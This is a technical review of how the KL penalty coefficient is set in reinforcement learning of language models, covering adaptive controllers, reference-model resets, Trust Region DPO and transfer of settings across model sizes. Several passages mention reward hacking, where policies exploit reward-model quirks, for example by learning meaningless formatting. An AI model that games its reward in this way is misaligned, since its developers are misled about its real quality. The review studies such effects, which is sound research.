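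The accuracy gain of 1.8 points is more meaningful, and it is large compared with the variation between seeds. But the fixed combination was a weak baseline. Hu and colleagues tried only three candidates, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, which also differed in the other five settings, and chose the one with 0.15. The controller could then move the coefficient anywhere from 0.03 to 0.35 while the other settings stayed fixed, and Hu and colleagues had tuned its gain and target on separate calibration data. A fixed coefficient of 0.08, for example, might have done as well as the controller.

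Adjusting any one of the six settings beat the fixed combination by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Even adjusting the sampling temperature gained 1.6 points, which also suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. The KL coefficient was among the more useful settings to adjust, but adjusting the number of checks helped slightly more.

A test of the full FSPO controller gives better evidence for adaptation. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.8% when the controller received only measurements from the start of training, and to 64.4% when its measurements were one interval out of date. Current information about the run helped, but the test involved all six settings, so it does not show how much the KL coefficient contributed.

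### Someone still has to choose the target

With a controller, practitioners choose a target KL instead of β. This helps when the right KL is easier to predict than the right β, which seems to be the case when the policy is larger but the reward model is the same. If the reward model is larger, a controller with the old target would keep the policy too close to the reference model, and might raise β to do so.

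With a verifiable reward, the right target also depends on how often the model already succeeds. A target of 0.33 nats, which is enough to raise a success rate of 50% to 88%, has very different effects on weaker and stronger models:

- If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, a policy held to 0.33 nats cannot exceed a success rate of about 41%, however long it trains.
- If the reference model succeeds 90% of the time, 0.11 nats is enough to reach 100%. The reward gives the policy no reason to move as far as 0.33 nats, so the controller keeps lowering β. After 300 updates at 2% each, β is about 1/430 of its starting value and the penalty has practically disappeared.

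Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A controller can hide this warning by holding the KL near its target while the coefficient β rises or falls steeply, so developers who use one should watch β as well.

Another problem is that reasoning models' responses often get longer during training. If responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens with the same KL per token, the KL of the whole response quadruples. A controller that targets the KL of the whole response would raise β and might hold back the longer reasoning. A per-token target, like the one in Pixelis, avoids this but allows four times as much total KL.

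Upper and lower limits on β prevent the worst outcomes, but they add two more settings to choose. While β stays at a limit, the run has a fixed coefficient.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a controller tuned on a small model works on a larger one. They trained FSPO on a reasoning task with a 3-billion-parameter model, then used it on the same kind of task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Controller used on the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Training trajectories with a failure |
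|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged from 3 billion | 66.4% | 20.4% |
| Copied, with its risk estimates recalibrated | 67.5% | 14.6% |
| Refitted at 7 billion | 68.2% | 12.6% |

The baseline method reached 66.1% at 7 billion parameters, so the unchanged controller kept only a small part of the 2.1-point advantage that refitting gave. Moving the controller to a different task at 3 billion parameters caused a similar loss, from 63.7% to 62.1%. FSPO has far more to learn than a simple KL controller, so it may transfer less well. Even so, the result fits Zhou's advice to retune the gains when the model size changes.

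### Why fixed coefficients returned

Lambert describes a return to small fixed values of β, with many recipes for reasoning models using no KL penalty. Some training libraries have made the same change. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, included an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers removed it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, the library behind the Tülu and OLMo models, now applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library and OpenDILab's LightRFT still include a controller. LightRFT also has a fixed version with the same interface but an update function that does nothing.

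One reason for the change is that the KL penalty has less to prevent when rewards are verifiable, and once developers set β to zero, there is no coefficient to adjust. If β is small and the run is short, the penalty may also have too little effect to justify a controller.

The main source of instability has also changed in some kinds of training. Agents that use tools may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and Lambert identifies the main cause of failure in such runs as a mismatch between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained. In the TMax experiments with terminal agents, instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns and did not appear below 5. A controller that measures the distance from the starting model does not detect this mismatch. Newer methods instead exclude tokens from the update when the two copies assign them probabilities that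 differ too much.

A controller also adds settings. A fixed penalty needs one number, while the rule from Ziegler and colleagues needs a starting β, a target, a gain and a clipping limit, and Zhou's version needs several more. For a single production run, trying two or three fixed values and watching the KL may be simpler. Controllers are more useful in research, where holding every run at the same KL lets researchers tell a better method from one that has only moved further from its reference model.

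## Resetting the reference model during training

A reference reset makes a recent copy of the policy the new reference model and keeps β the same, whereas a controller changes only β. Developers have used resets to keep long reasoning runs improving, and in some experiments on small models resets also reduced overoptimisation. However, after a reset the penalty no longer limits how far the policy has moved from the model it started as.

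### What a reset changes

A reset copies the policy's weights into the reference model. The policy doesn't change, so its responses and rewards are the same just after the reset, but the KL penalty has no effect until the policy moves away from the new reference.

The developer also has to decide whether to reset the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, computes each step from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With common settings, these averages reach back about 10 and 1,000 steps respectively, so after a reference reset they still contain some of the pull towards the old reference model. Clearing them removes that pull, but without that history, Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate.

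NVIDIA has tried both clearing and keeping the optimiser state when resetting the reference model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, cleared it at each reset. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, also from NVIDIA, describes a later recipe that keeps it. Neither publication compares the two choices.

### When to reset

The simplest approach is to reset the reference model at a fixed interval, such as the 400 steps that DeepSeek used. Liu and colleagues instead reset it when validation scores fell or stopped improving, which sometimes coincided with a sudden jump in the KL. ProRL v2 combines the two approaches, resetting every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL jumps or validation scores stall.

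A fixed reset interval is easier to reproduce, but some models will move further than others between resets. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy moved away from its reference model more slowly. With the same interval, a larger policy would therefore move less between resets, measured in KL.

If falling scores trigger the reset, copying the latest weights would make a damaged model the new reference, and the KL penalty would then hinder its recovery. The ProRL v2 post is unclear about which weights become the reference, since it gives the current policy in one place and the best checkpoint so far in another.

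In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained four models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. They used a moving reference to stop the policy from shortening its reasoning too abruptly. They tuned the reset interval and β together, which is sensible because both affect how far the policy can move, and kept the most accurate combination. All their main runs used the moving reference, so the results do not show how much it helped.

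### Elastic Reset

An older method, Elastic Reset, moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, kept a running average of the policy's weights, beginning with the initial model. After each update,

new average = η · (old average) + (1 − η) · (policy)

Every n steps, training resets the policy to the average, then resets the average to the initial model. PPO's value model keeps its weights, which helps the policy regain its reward quickly. Any KL penalty uses the initial model as its reference throughout.

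The largest test compared PPO with and without Elastic Reset on LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions, with β = 0.02 in both cases. Ordinary PPO lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the score stayed at 11.0% and the reward rose slightly more (by 0.96 instead of 0.81). The timing slightly favors Elastic Reset, because the second reset came at epoch 520 of 600 and the final model had little time to drift again.

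On a smaller task with GPT-2, Elastic Reset with no KL penalty did as well as PPO with its best KL penalty. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to reset frequency, but changing the frequency barely affected the tradeoff between reward and drift on this task.

### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference model forward during DPO training. They tried two versions. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update mixes the two sets of weights after every step:

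new reference = α · (policy) + (1 − α) · (old reference)

The names "soft" and "hard" are slightly misleading. With soft updates at α = 0.6, which worked best, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 1% after five steps. The soft reference therefore stays very close to the current policy, while a hard reference with τ = 512 can be hundreds of steps old.

Moving the reference helps DPO for a reason that does not apply to PPO or GRPO. DPO learns little from a pair of responses once the implied reward of the preferred one is far enough above that of the rejected one. A reset returns every implied reward to zero, so DPO can learn from all the pairs again. Gorbatovski and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, leaving more probability for text unlike anything in the dataset. They suggest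 that the problem becomes hard to reverse as the loss flattens, and that moving the reference makes it easier to correct.

In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue task, updating the reference model during training made little difference while the KL from the original model was low. At higher KL, GPT-4's ratings of responses from ordinary DPO models fell. Ratings for models with a moving reference fell less and reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not produce the same improvement.

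Gorbatovski and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 at 2.8 billion parameters, then reused them at 6.9 and 12 billion. At each size, they compared the moving reference with a fixed one on two tasks, using DPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad). The table shows the number of these six comparisons in which the moving reference won more often than it lost.

| Pythia model | Soft update, α = 0.6 | Hard update, τ = 512 |
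|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 5 | 6 |
| 6.9B | 2 | 5 |
| 12B | 3 | 4 |

Both settings did best at the size where the researchers had tuned them, and the hard update carried over better to other sizes. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so a gap of less than about 8 percentage points between wins and losses could be due to chance, and many gaps were smaller. The researchers had also tuned β at 2.8 billion parameters, so the update settings may not have caused the weaker results at other sizes.

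The settings for Llama 3 8B changed to α = 0.8 and τ = 32, which made hard updates sixteen times as frequent. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.7% with hard updates and 18.2% with DPO, though the DPO figure came from another team's run. The training data and model family had also changed, so the shorter interval is not evidence that reset frequency should depend on model size.

### Several rounds have the optimum of a smaller coefficient

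The formula for the optimal policy shows what resets do if every round of training reaches its optimum. In the first round, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the original reference model's, multiplied by exp(r/β):

π₁ ∝ ρ · exp(r/β)

After a reset, π₁ is the new reference, so the second round multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = ρ · exp(2r/β)

After i rounds,

πᵢ ∝ ρ · exp( i · r/β ) = ρ · exp( r / (β/i) )

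If every round uses the same reward and reaches its optimum before the reference model is reset to the current policy, i rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as a single round with the original reference model and a coefficient of β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.05 therefore match one round at β = 0.01. If β differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up to the value of 1/β for the equivalent single round.

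The table uses the earlier example with two responses, where A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. Every round uses β = 2.

| Round | Probability of A | Matching fixed β | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.021 | 0.22 |
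| 4 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.42 |

The rule also assumes that the penalty has the same gradient as the true KL. With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the optimum is different and resets weaken the restraint more than the rule predicts. In the same example, five rounds with k3 at β = 1 would give A a probability of 0.98, while one round at β = 0.2 would give it 0.91. With the true KL, both would give 0.99.

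### Smaller and scheduled coefficients did not match resets

If the equivalence fully explained the effect of resets, a developer could skip them and start with a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training comparisons and judged the results. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the reward scale stayed the same from round to round.

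The comparison is clearest in two runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. One used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 without resets. By step 1,200, both had similar scores from the reward model they trained against, roughly as the equivalence predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. Longer training can't explain the gap, because both runs had taken the same number of steps.

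Ackermann and colleagues also tried fixed coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, but none matched the gold score of the resets at the same KL from the original model. With resets, the gold score also depended on how the policy reached a given KL, whereas in the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues it depended only on the KL itself.

A third test kept the original reference model but lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. In theory, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference model every round. It did clearly better than a constant β but worse than resets, probably because its penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the original model, while resets keep the policy near the good solution from the previous round.

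Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to flatter optima. At a sharp optimum, a small change in the policy's weights causes a large drop in reward. They argue that such peaks often come from quirks of the reward model, such as a high score for one odd piece of formatting, while real quality changes more gradually. The reward model should therefore be more accurate at a flatter optimum.

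Sharpness was measured as the largest drop in reward across 32 random changes to the policy's weights. After each reset, the gradients grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradients shrank, the optimum became flatter and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better. The next round started from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

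If this explanation is right, resetting as soon as the reward stops rising is too early, because the useful flattening comes afterwards. Longer rounds did give a better tradeoff between gold score and KL in runs of 1,500 steps, but Ackermann and colleagues settled on rounds of 200 steps because rounds of 400 took too much compute.

The measurements fit the explanation, but they come from one small model and show only that sharpness and reward errors fell together. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. Penalising large gradients directly also worked well in experiments, which makes the explanation more plausible but does not show that resets work for the same reason.

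Resets also change which values of β are worth trying. Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.10 without them. Copying β = 0.3 from a run with resets into one without them would make the KL penalty several times too strong.

### The advantage shrank in larger models

The table gives each method's win rate against reference responses, using the best β that Ackermann and colleagues found for that method. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses to general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset.

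| Task and policy | Fixed reference | With resets | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | +0.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | −0.5 |
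| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | −3.6 |

In all three model series, resets helped the smallest model most. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. At 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, an ordinary tuned penalty did better than resets.

This is weak evidence for a trend with size. Two of the series have only two sizes, and none goes above 3 billion parameters. The reward model grew along with the policy, because both started from the same fine-tuned model at each size. On the instruction task, the 3-billion-parameter reward model was also trained on half as many comparisons as the smaller ones, and the policy trained for at most 500 steps, which allows only two resets at the usual interval.

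The variation between repeated runs is also large. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment three times, including the fine-tuning and the reward model. The fixed reference won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons, and resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages are almost equal, at 30.4% and 30.6%, so the half-point loss in the table is not meaningful. The 3.6-point loss at 3 billion parameters could also be due to chance.

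Resets came out ahead in only one of the repeated runs, by almost four points, and that run had the most accurate reward model. The repeated runs therefore don't support a natural explanation for the trend, that larger reward models make fewer errors and so leave less for resets to correct.

Moving the reference had little effect on DPO in the same summarisation experiments, where Trust Region DPO's win rate was between 1.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher than ordinary DPO's. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. The large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues saw did not carry over to this task.

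### NVIDIA's long reasoning runs

Resets became better known through reasoning models, where the aim was to keep a run improving for thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 automatically checked problems, with β set to 0.0001. They found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and that the policy learned less from each update as training went on.

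It is surprising that such a small coefficient could have this effect, but the estimator may partly explain it. The penalty used k3, which contains the ratio ρ/π. If the policy samples a token to which it assigns 1/22,000 of the reference model's probability, k3 is about 22,000. Even at β = 0.0001, that token adds 2.2 to the penalty, which is as large as a typical advantage. A few such tokens could outweigh the rest of a response. ProRL v2 uses k2 and limits the log-ratio to between −10 and 10, so at the same β no token could add more than 0.005.

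The training took eight runs, one after another. The table shows what changed in each.

| Run | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores improved, then fell near the end |
| 2 | A reset, with the same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | New data on following instructions | Responses suddenly became longer as the model repeated itself |
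| 4 and 5 | A penalty for responses that fail to end properly | Scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per question instead of 16, and two resets | Scores improved again |
| 8 | A limit of about 16,000 tokens, and 16 responses per question | Small gains on hard mathematics and larger ones elsewhere |

By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains reflect the whole recipe, and the resets' own contribution is unknown because most of the later ones came with new data, a different reward or more responses.

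Run 2 is better evidence because only the reference model and the optimiser state were reset, while the rest of the set-up stayed the same. When Liu and colleagues extended run 1 without the reset, scores on competitive programming fell sharply, whereas performance kept improving after the reset. The old reference model, the optimiser's history or ordinary variation between runs could each explain the difference.

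The β/i rule does not explain the improvement, because at β = 0.0001 the KL penalty barely restrains the optimum even in the first round. Lowering β to β/i over a few more rounds would therefore change the optimum very little. If the reset helped, it must have done so by changing how training proceeded.

Liu and colleagues also compared training without a KL penalty (β = 0) to training with a small one (β = 0.0001). Without the penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its word choices are) dropped early and stayed low. The small penalty slowed the drop, as did a change to the clipping rule borrowed from DAPO, and they used both in the final recipe. This comparison supports using a small penalty to keep outputs varied, but it does not test resets or show how much the penalty added to the final accuracy.

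ProRL argues that recipes without a KL penalty mostly start from base models, while a model that already reasons well has more worth preserving. Yet the Skywork-OR1 team, which also started from a model distilled from R1, removed its penalty because it kept pulling the policy back toward the reference model. Resetting the reference would have been another way to stop that pull, but neither team compared the two remedies.

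### Where longer training stalled

ProRL v2 trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model for more than 3,000 steps. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* compares two ways of continuing from step 3,000, one with the old recipe's 16 responses per question and one with 512, a method the paper calls BroRL. The last column shows scores on Reasoning Gym, the source of the logic puzzles.

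| Training after step 3,000 | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 225 steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL, 535 steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 134 steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL, 419 steps | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The old recipe's scores show a milder problem than the stagnation and later degradation NVIDIA describes. Between 225 and 535 extra steps, the math score barely changed, the code score rose by half a point and the logic puzzle score fell by 0.65 points. All three were still above their level at step 3,000. However, BroRL did better on every test in slightly less time.

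The old recipe calls for a reset at least every 500 steps, so resets alone evidently did not restore fast progress. NVIDIA blames the slow progress on noisy updates from too few responses per question, a problem that changing the reference model would not fix. The comparison has no run without resets, so we can't rule out that training would have stalled sooner without them.

Anyone reproducing ProRL v2 should check whether their software resets the reference model. NVIDIA's guide to running the recipe in its training library, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, covers the clipping, sampling and reward changes but does not mention reference resets.

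### The penalty no longer limits total drift

After a reset, the KL in the training log measures only the movement since that reset. In the table of five rounds at β = 2, the logged KL never exceeds 0.03 nats and shrinks each round, while the distance from the original model grows to 0.42. The five logged values add up to only 0.10, so their sum also understates that distance.

The KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to preserve earlier abilities. Both purposes concern the policy's distance from the original model, but after a reset the penalty measures distance from the new reference. The original model also includes any safety training that developers gave it before reinforcement learning, and after enough resets the penalty no longer protects that training.

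Resets can also make bad habits harder to unlearn. Suppose a policy has learned to earn reward with meaningless formatting, as some did when a language model judged their mathematics. If a reset happens at that point, the new reference model produces the same formatting, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping it.

Using a running average as the reference also puts no limit on the model's total distance from its starting point. Zhou's controller for Pixelis, for example, kept the KL near its target, but it measured that KL from a running average rather than from the starting model.

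A reset can also disrupt an adaptive controller. Because the KL falls to zero, the controller starts lowering β, as it does at the beginning of a run. With a reset every 200 steps, β might be falling and recovering for much of each round. Holding β constant for a while after each reset would avoid this.

Developers who use resets should therefore keep the original weights and separately log the policy's KL from the original model. Measuring this KL requires generating responses with the current policy and calculating their probabilities under both models. The check doesn't need gradients from the original model and can run at intervals on a small sample of prompts, so the overhead is modest. Some prompts should come from outside the training task, where drift is least likely to show up in the reward. If the KL from the original model passes a limit chosen in advance, the developer can stop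 the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or add a second penalty towards the original model.

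## Tests of carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers who pretrain language models can tune the learning rate on a small model and convert it for a large one using maximal update parametrisation (μP). No published study appears to have applied μP to reinforcement learning of language models, or to have tested whether any scaling rule keeps the best KL coefficient β the same across model sizes. The closest evidence comes from a few experiments that varied β or a similar setting for other reasons, and from large scaling studies that set β to zero or kept it fixed.

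### How μP converts a learning rate

A network's width is the number of values in each hidden layer. Each value is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before. At each step, the Adam optimiser moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. These moves all follow the gradient, so their effects add up, and a wider layer changes more in one step.

If the incoming values are about 1 in size and the learning rate is 0.001, one step at width 256 can change a value in the next layer by up to 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. At width 4,096, the same learning rate allows a change of about 4.1, which could easily make training unstable. μP divides the learning rate for these weights by the increase in width, which is 16 here. This lowers the learning rate to 0.0000625 and the largest change to about 0.26.

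*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced this way of reusing settings, gives separate rules for the other layers. Input weights keep the same learning rate, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with width. Output weights have their learning rate reduced as much as hidden weights do, and they also start smaller: in the example, their initial standard deviation falls sixteenfold instead of the usual fourfold. Lowering the learning rate for every layer would leave the input layer of a wide model barely learning.

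The largest test used the widths in this example. The researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to pretrain a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the new model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. The comparison was not entirely fair because the new model used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision. In a smaller but cleaner translation experiment, copying settings to a model four times as wide made training diverge without μP, while with μP the copied settings worked at least as well as tuning the large model directly on the same compute budget.

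### What μP leaves open

*Tensor Programs V* lists regularisation settings, such as weight decay and dropout, among those that do not transfer. The right amount of regularisation depends on both model size and the amount of data, and μP's rules account only for the model. β is also a regularisation strength, and its best value depends on the errors in the reward and on how often the model already succeeds. Width determines neither of these. *u-μP* (2024), a later version of the method, notes that nobody has shown good transfer for every setting in use.

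Training length also limits transfer. In *Tensor Programs V*, settings transferred to longer runs if the small model trained for at least about 5,000 steps, but many reinforcement learning runs are much shorter. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites newer research in which μP helped mainly early in pretraining, unless developers also adjusted the weight decay.

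A reinforcement learning run also starts from an existing checkpoint. μP specifies how to draw the random weights at the start of pretraining, and these are already set when reinforcement learning begins. *Tensor Programs V* warns that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

The theory is still narrow too. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a constant as width grows, but only for linear networks trained by plain gradient descent on a squared error. Hayou also notes that tests of μP on language models have had mixed results. Other researchers have extended the rules to more architectures and optimisers (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, 2026), but those extensions also concern the learning rate.

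μP could still help indirectly in short runs, where the learning rate has more influence on the realised KL than β does. If models of different widths change their outputs by similar amounts per step, their KL values might end up closer together.

*From log π to π* (2026) provides the nearest rule in reinforcement learning of language models, scaling the learning rate across models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It assumes that each parameter's gradient is equally noisy at every model size and requires the total noise in each update to stay constant. The learning rate must then be inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, so the largest model gets about a third of the smallest one's rate. If only width grows, the parameter count rises with the square of width, so the learning rate is inversely proportional to width, as in μP. The rule does not cover how to change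 β.

### Settings found by automated search

In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one language model to direct the training of another. Their system trains the model for a while, reads the logs, and then continues from a saved checkpoint with new settings. They ran it on Qwen3-4B with GRPO for four tasks. The table shows the KL coefficients used in the best run for each task.

| Task | KL coefficient in successive stages |
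|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.003, 0.005 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Music theory | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.002 |
| General science | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.002 |

The system changed β in 12 of the 13 transitions between stages, more often than any other setting. Nine changes were increases, and every run ended with a larger β than it started with. Fang and colleagues conclude that the best strategies raise β in response to problems and lower it in anticipation of progress. But all three decreases also followed problems: truncated responses in chemistry, falling validation scores in music theory and a sharp loss of variety in general science.

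We can't tell how much these changes to β helped, because the system usually changed several settings at once. In music theory, it doubled β and made several other cautious changes, and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then reversed most of these changes and accuracy rose to 83.0%, but the new stage also ran for 100 steps instead of 20.

Fang and colleagues reused the music theory schedule on the other three tasks with the same 4-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a schedule that kept β and the learning rate constant and increased only the response length and the number of responses per question. The music theory schedule scored 4.7 points higher on chemistry, about the same on general science and 1.6 points lower on biomedical questions. Because the schedule did not carry over reliably between tasks, it is unlikely to carry over reliably between model sizes.

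Their experiment on model size covered only music theory. At each size they reused the search system rather than the settings it had found for the 4-billion-parameter model. The table compares the search system's results with those of a standard recipe that used β = 0.001 throughout.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before training | Standard recipe | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 32.4% | 53.0% | 72.4% |
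| 1.7B | 31.6% | 52.2% | 62.4% |
| 4B | 51.4% | 65.8% | 82.2% |
| 8B | 52.6% | Ran out of memory | 83.6% |

The search beat the copied standard recipe by 10 to 19 points. The recipe made only one pass through the data, while the search could choose longer training and change many other settings, so the gap doesn't show that 0.001 was a poor β. The results for each model size include accuracy but not the coefficients used.

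A separate experiment comes closer to testing β. Fang and colleagues started a search on the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a deliberately poor β of 0.01, and the system gradually lowered it to 0.002. The best 4-billion-parameter run on the same task used values between 0.001 and 0.002. Similar coefficients therefore worked for two models that differ almost sevenfold in size. This is only slight evidence for transfer, because the language models that chose the settings may tend to choose such values whatever the size of the model being trained.

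### A small model guiding a larger one

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, reuse what a small model has learned instead of its settings. Like Direct-OPD, their method trains a small "proxy" first and then rewards a larger target model for changing in the same way. The coefficient λ sets the penalty for leaving the target's own starting point. For each token, the target's reward is

(log-ratio of the trained proxy to the original proxy) − λ · (log-ratio of the target to its original version)

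λ differs from β because it weighs one log-ratio against another, so it has no unit, while β is measured in reward per nat. The two are related in the ideal case. If the proxy has reached its optimum for some β, the target's optimum is the one it would reach on the original reward with a coefficient of λ · β. At λ = 1, the target effectively inherits the proxy's β.

Fu and colleagues varied λ on mathematics with Qwen3-8B as the target. Curves fitted to the scores peaked at λ near 1.08 with a 4-billion-parameter proxy and 1.57 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. In the ideal case, these peaks imply that β would carry over almost unchanged from 4 to 8 billion parameters but would need to rise by more than half from 1.7 to 8 billion.

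That reading probably overstates the support for the theory. The proxies trained for only 500 steps on mathematics, so they may have been far from any optimum. The smaller proxy may also have learned a less accurate signal, so that the target did better when it followed that signal less closely. The position of the peak is uncertain too, because with the smaller proxy the best of three tested values was 1.75 on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on AIME 2025. The target was always the same size, so the sweep cannot show how λ should change for a larger target.

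The researchers chose λ on mathematics (1.0 for the larger proxy and 1.5 for the smaller) and reused it for code and instruction following without further tuning. Average scores rose on both tasks. With the larger proxy, the target improved from 24.1% to 35.3% on code and from 30.6% to 56.3% on instruction following. Without a sweep on each task, we don't know how much better a tuned λ would have been.

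### Two conflicting signs about β itself

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a KL coefficient of β = 0.04, which DeepSeekMath had used at 7 billion parameters, significantly reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A smaller β worked better, but reducing it further did not help. Model size is only one possible reason, because the small model also trained with 2 to 8 responses per question instead of 64, and 0.04 may not have been the best value for the 7-billion-parameter model.

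One argument for copying β comes from RLHF experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, and the curves for different policies were roughly parallel when they shared the same reward models. The researchers explain the square root by noting that a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to the change but raises the KL in proportion to its square.

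If the curves have the same slope at every size, a copied β would produce the same realised KL in any run long enough to settle. But the curves plot the reward model's scores, so they cannot show whether that KL is equally good for true quality at each size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty trained well while using only a small amount of KL, and takes this as a sign that useful KL budgets vary with model size.

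### Scaling studies without a penalty

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a larger mixture-of-experts model with about 17 billion parameters active per token. They set the KL coefficient β to zero throughout, as in other large training runs.

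Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, ScaleRL, ran for more than 7,000 steps on both models and stayed stable. A setting of β = 0 therefore carried over to the larger model, at least in a recipe with other safeguards, such as a cap on the weight given to outdated responses and higher precision in the final layer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues did not test a small β for comparison. They also fitted their curves to results on held-out problems from the training dataset, which would not reveal a loss of other abilities.

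The study is more useful as a guide to tuning. Khatri and colleagues fitted the improvement in pass rate after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

gain = (largest possible gain) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction of later results from early ones held when compute doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

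Short tests can favour the wrong setting because a setting that improves results quickly may have a lower ceiling. Suppose one β allows a gain of up to 30 points and gets halfway there in 2,000 GPU-hours, while another allows up to 40 points but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. With B = 1 for both, the first leads by 10 points to 8 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 32 to 27 after 16,000.

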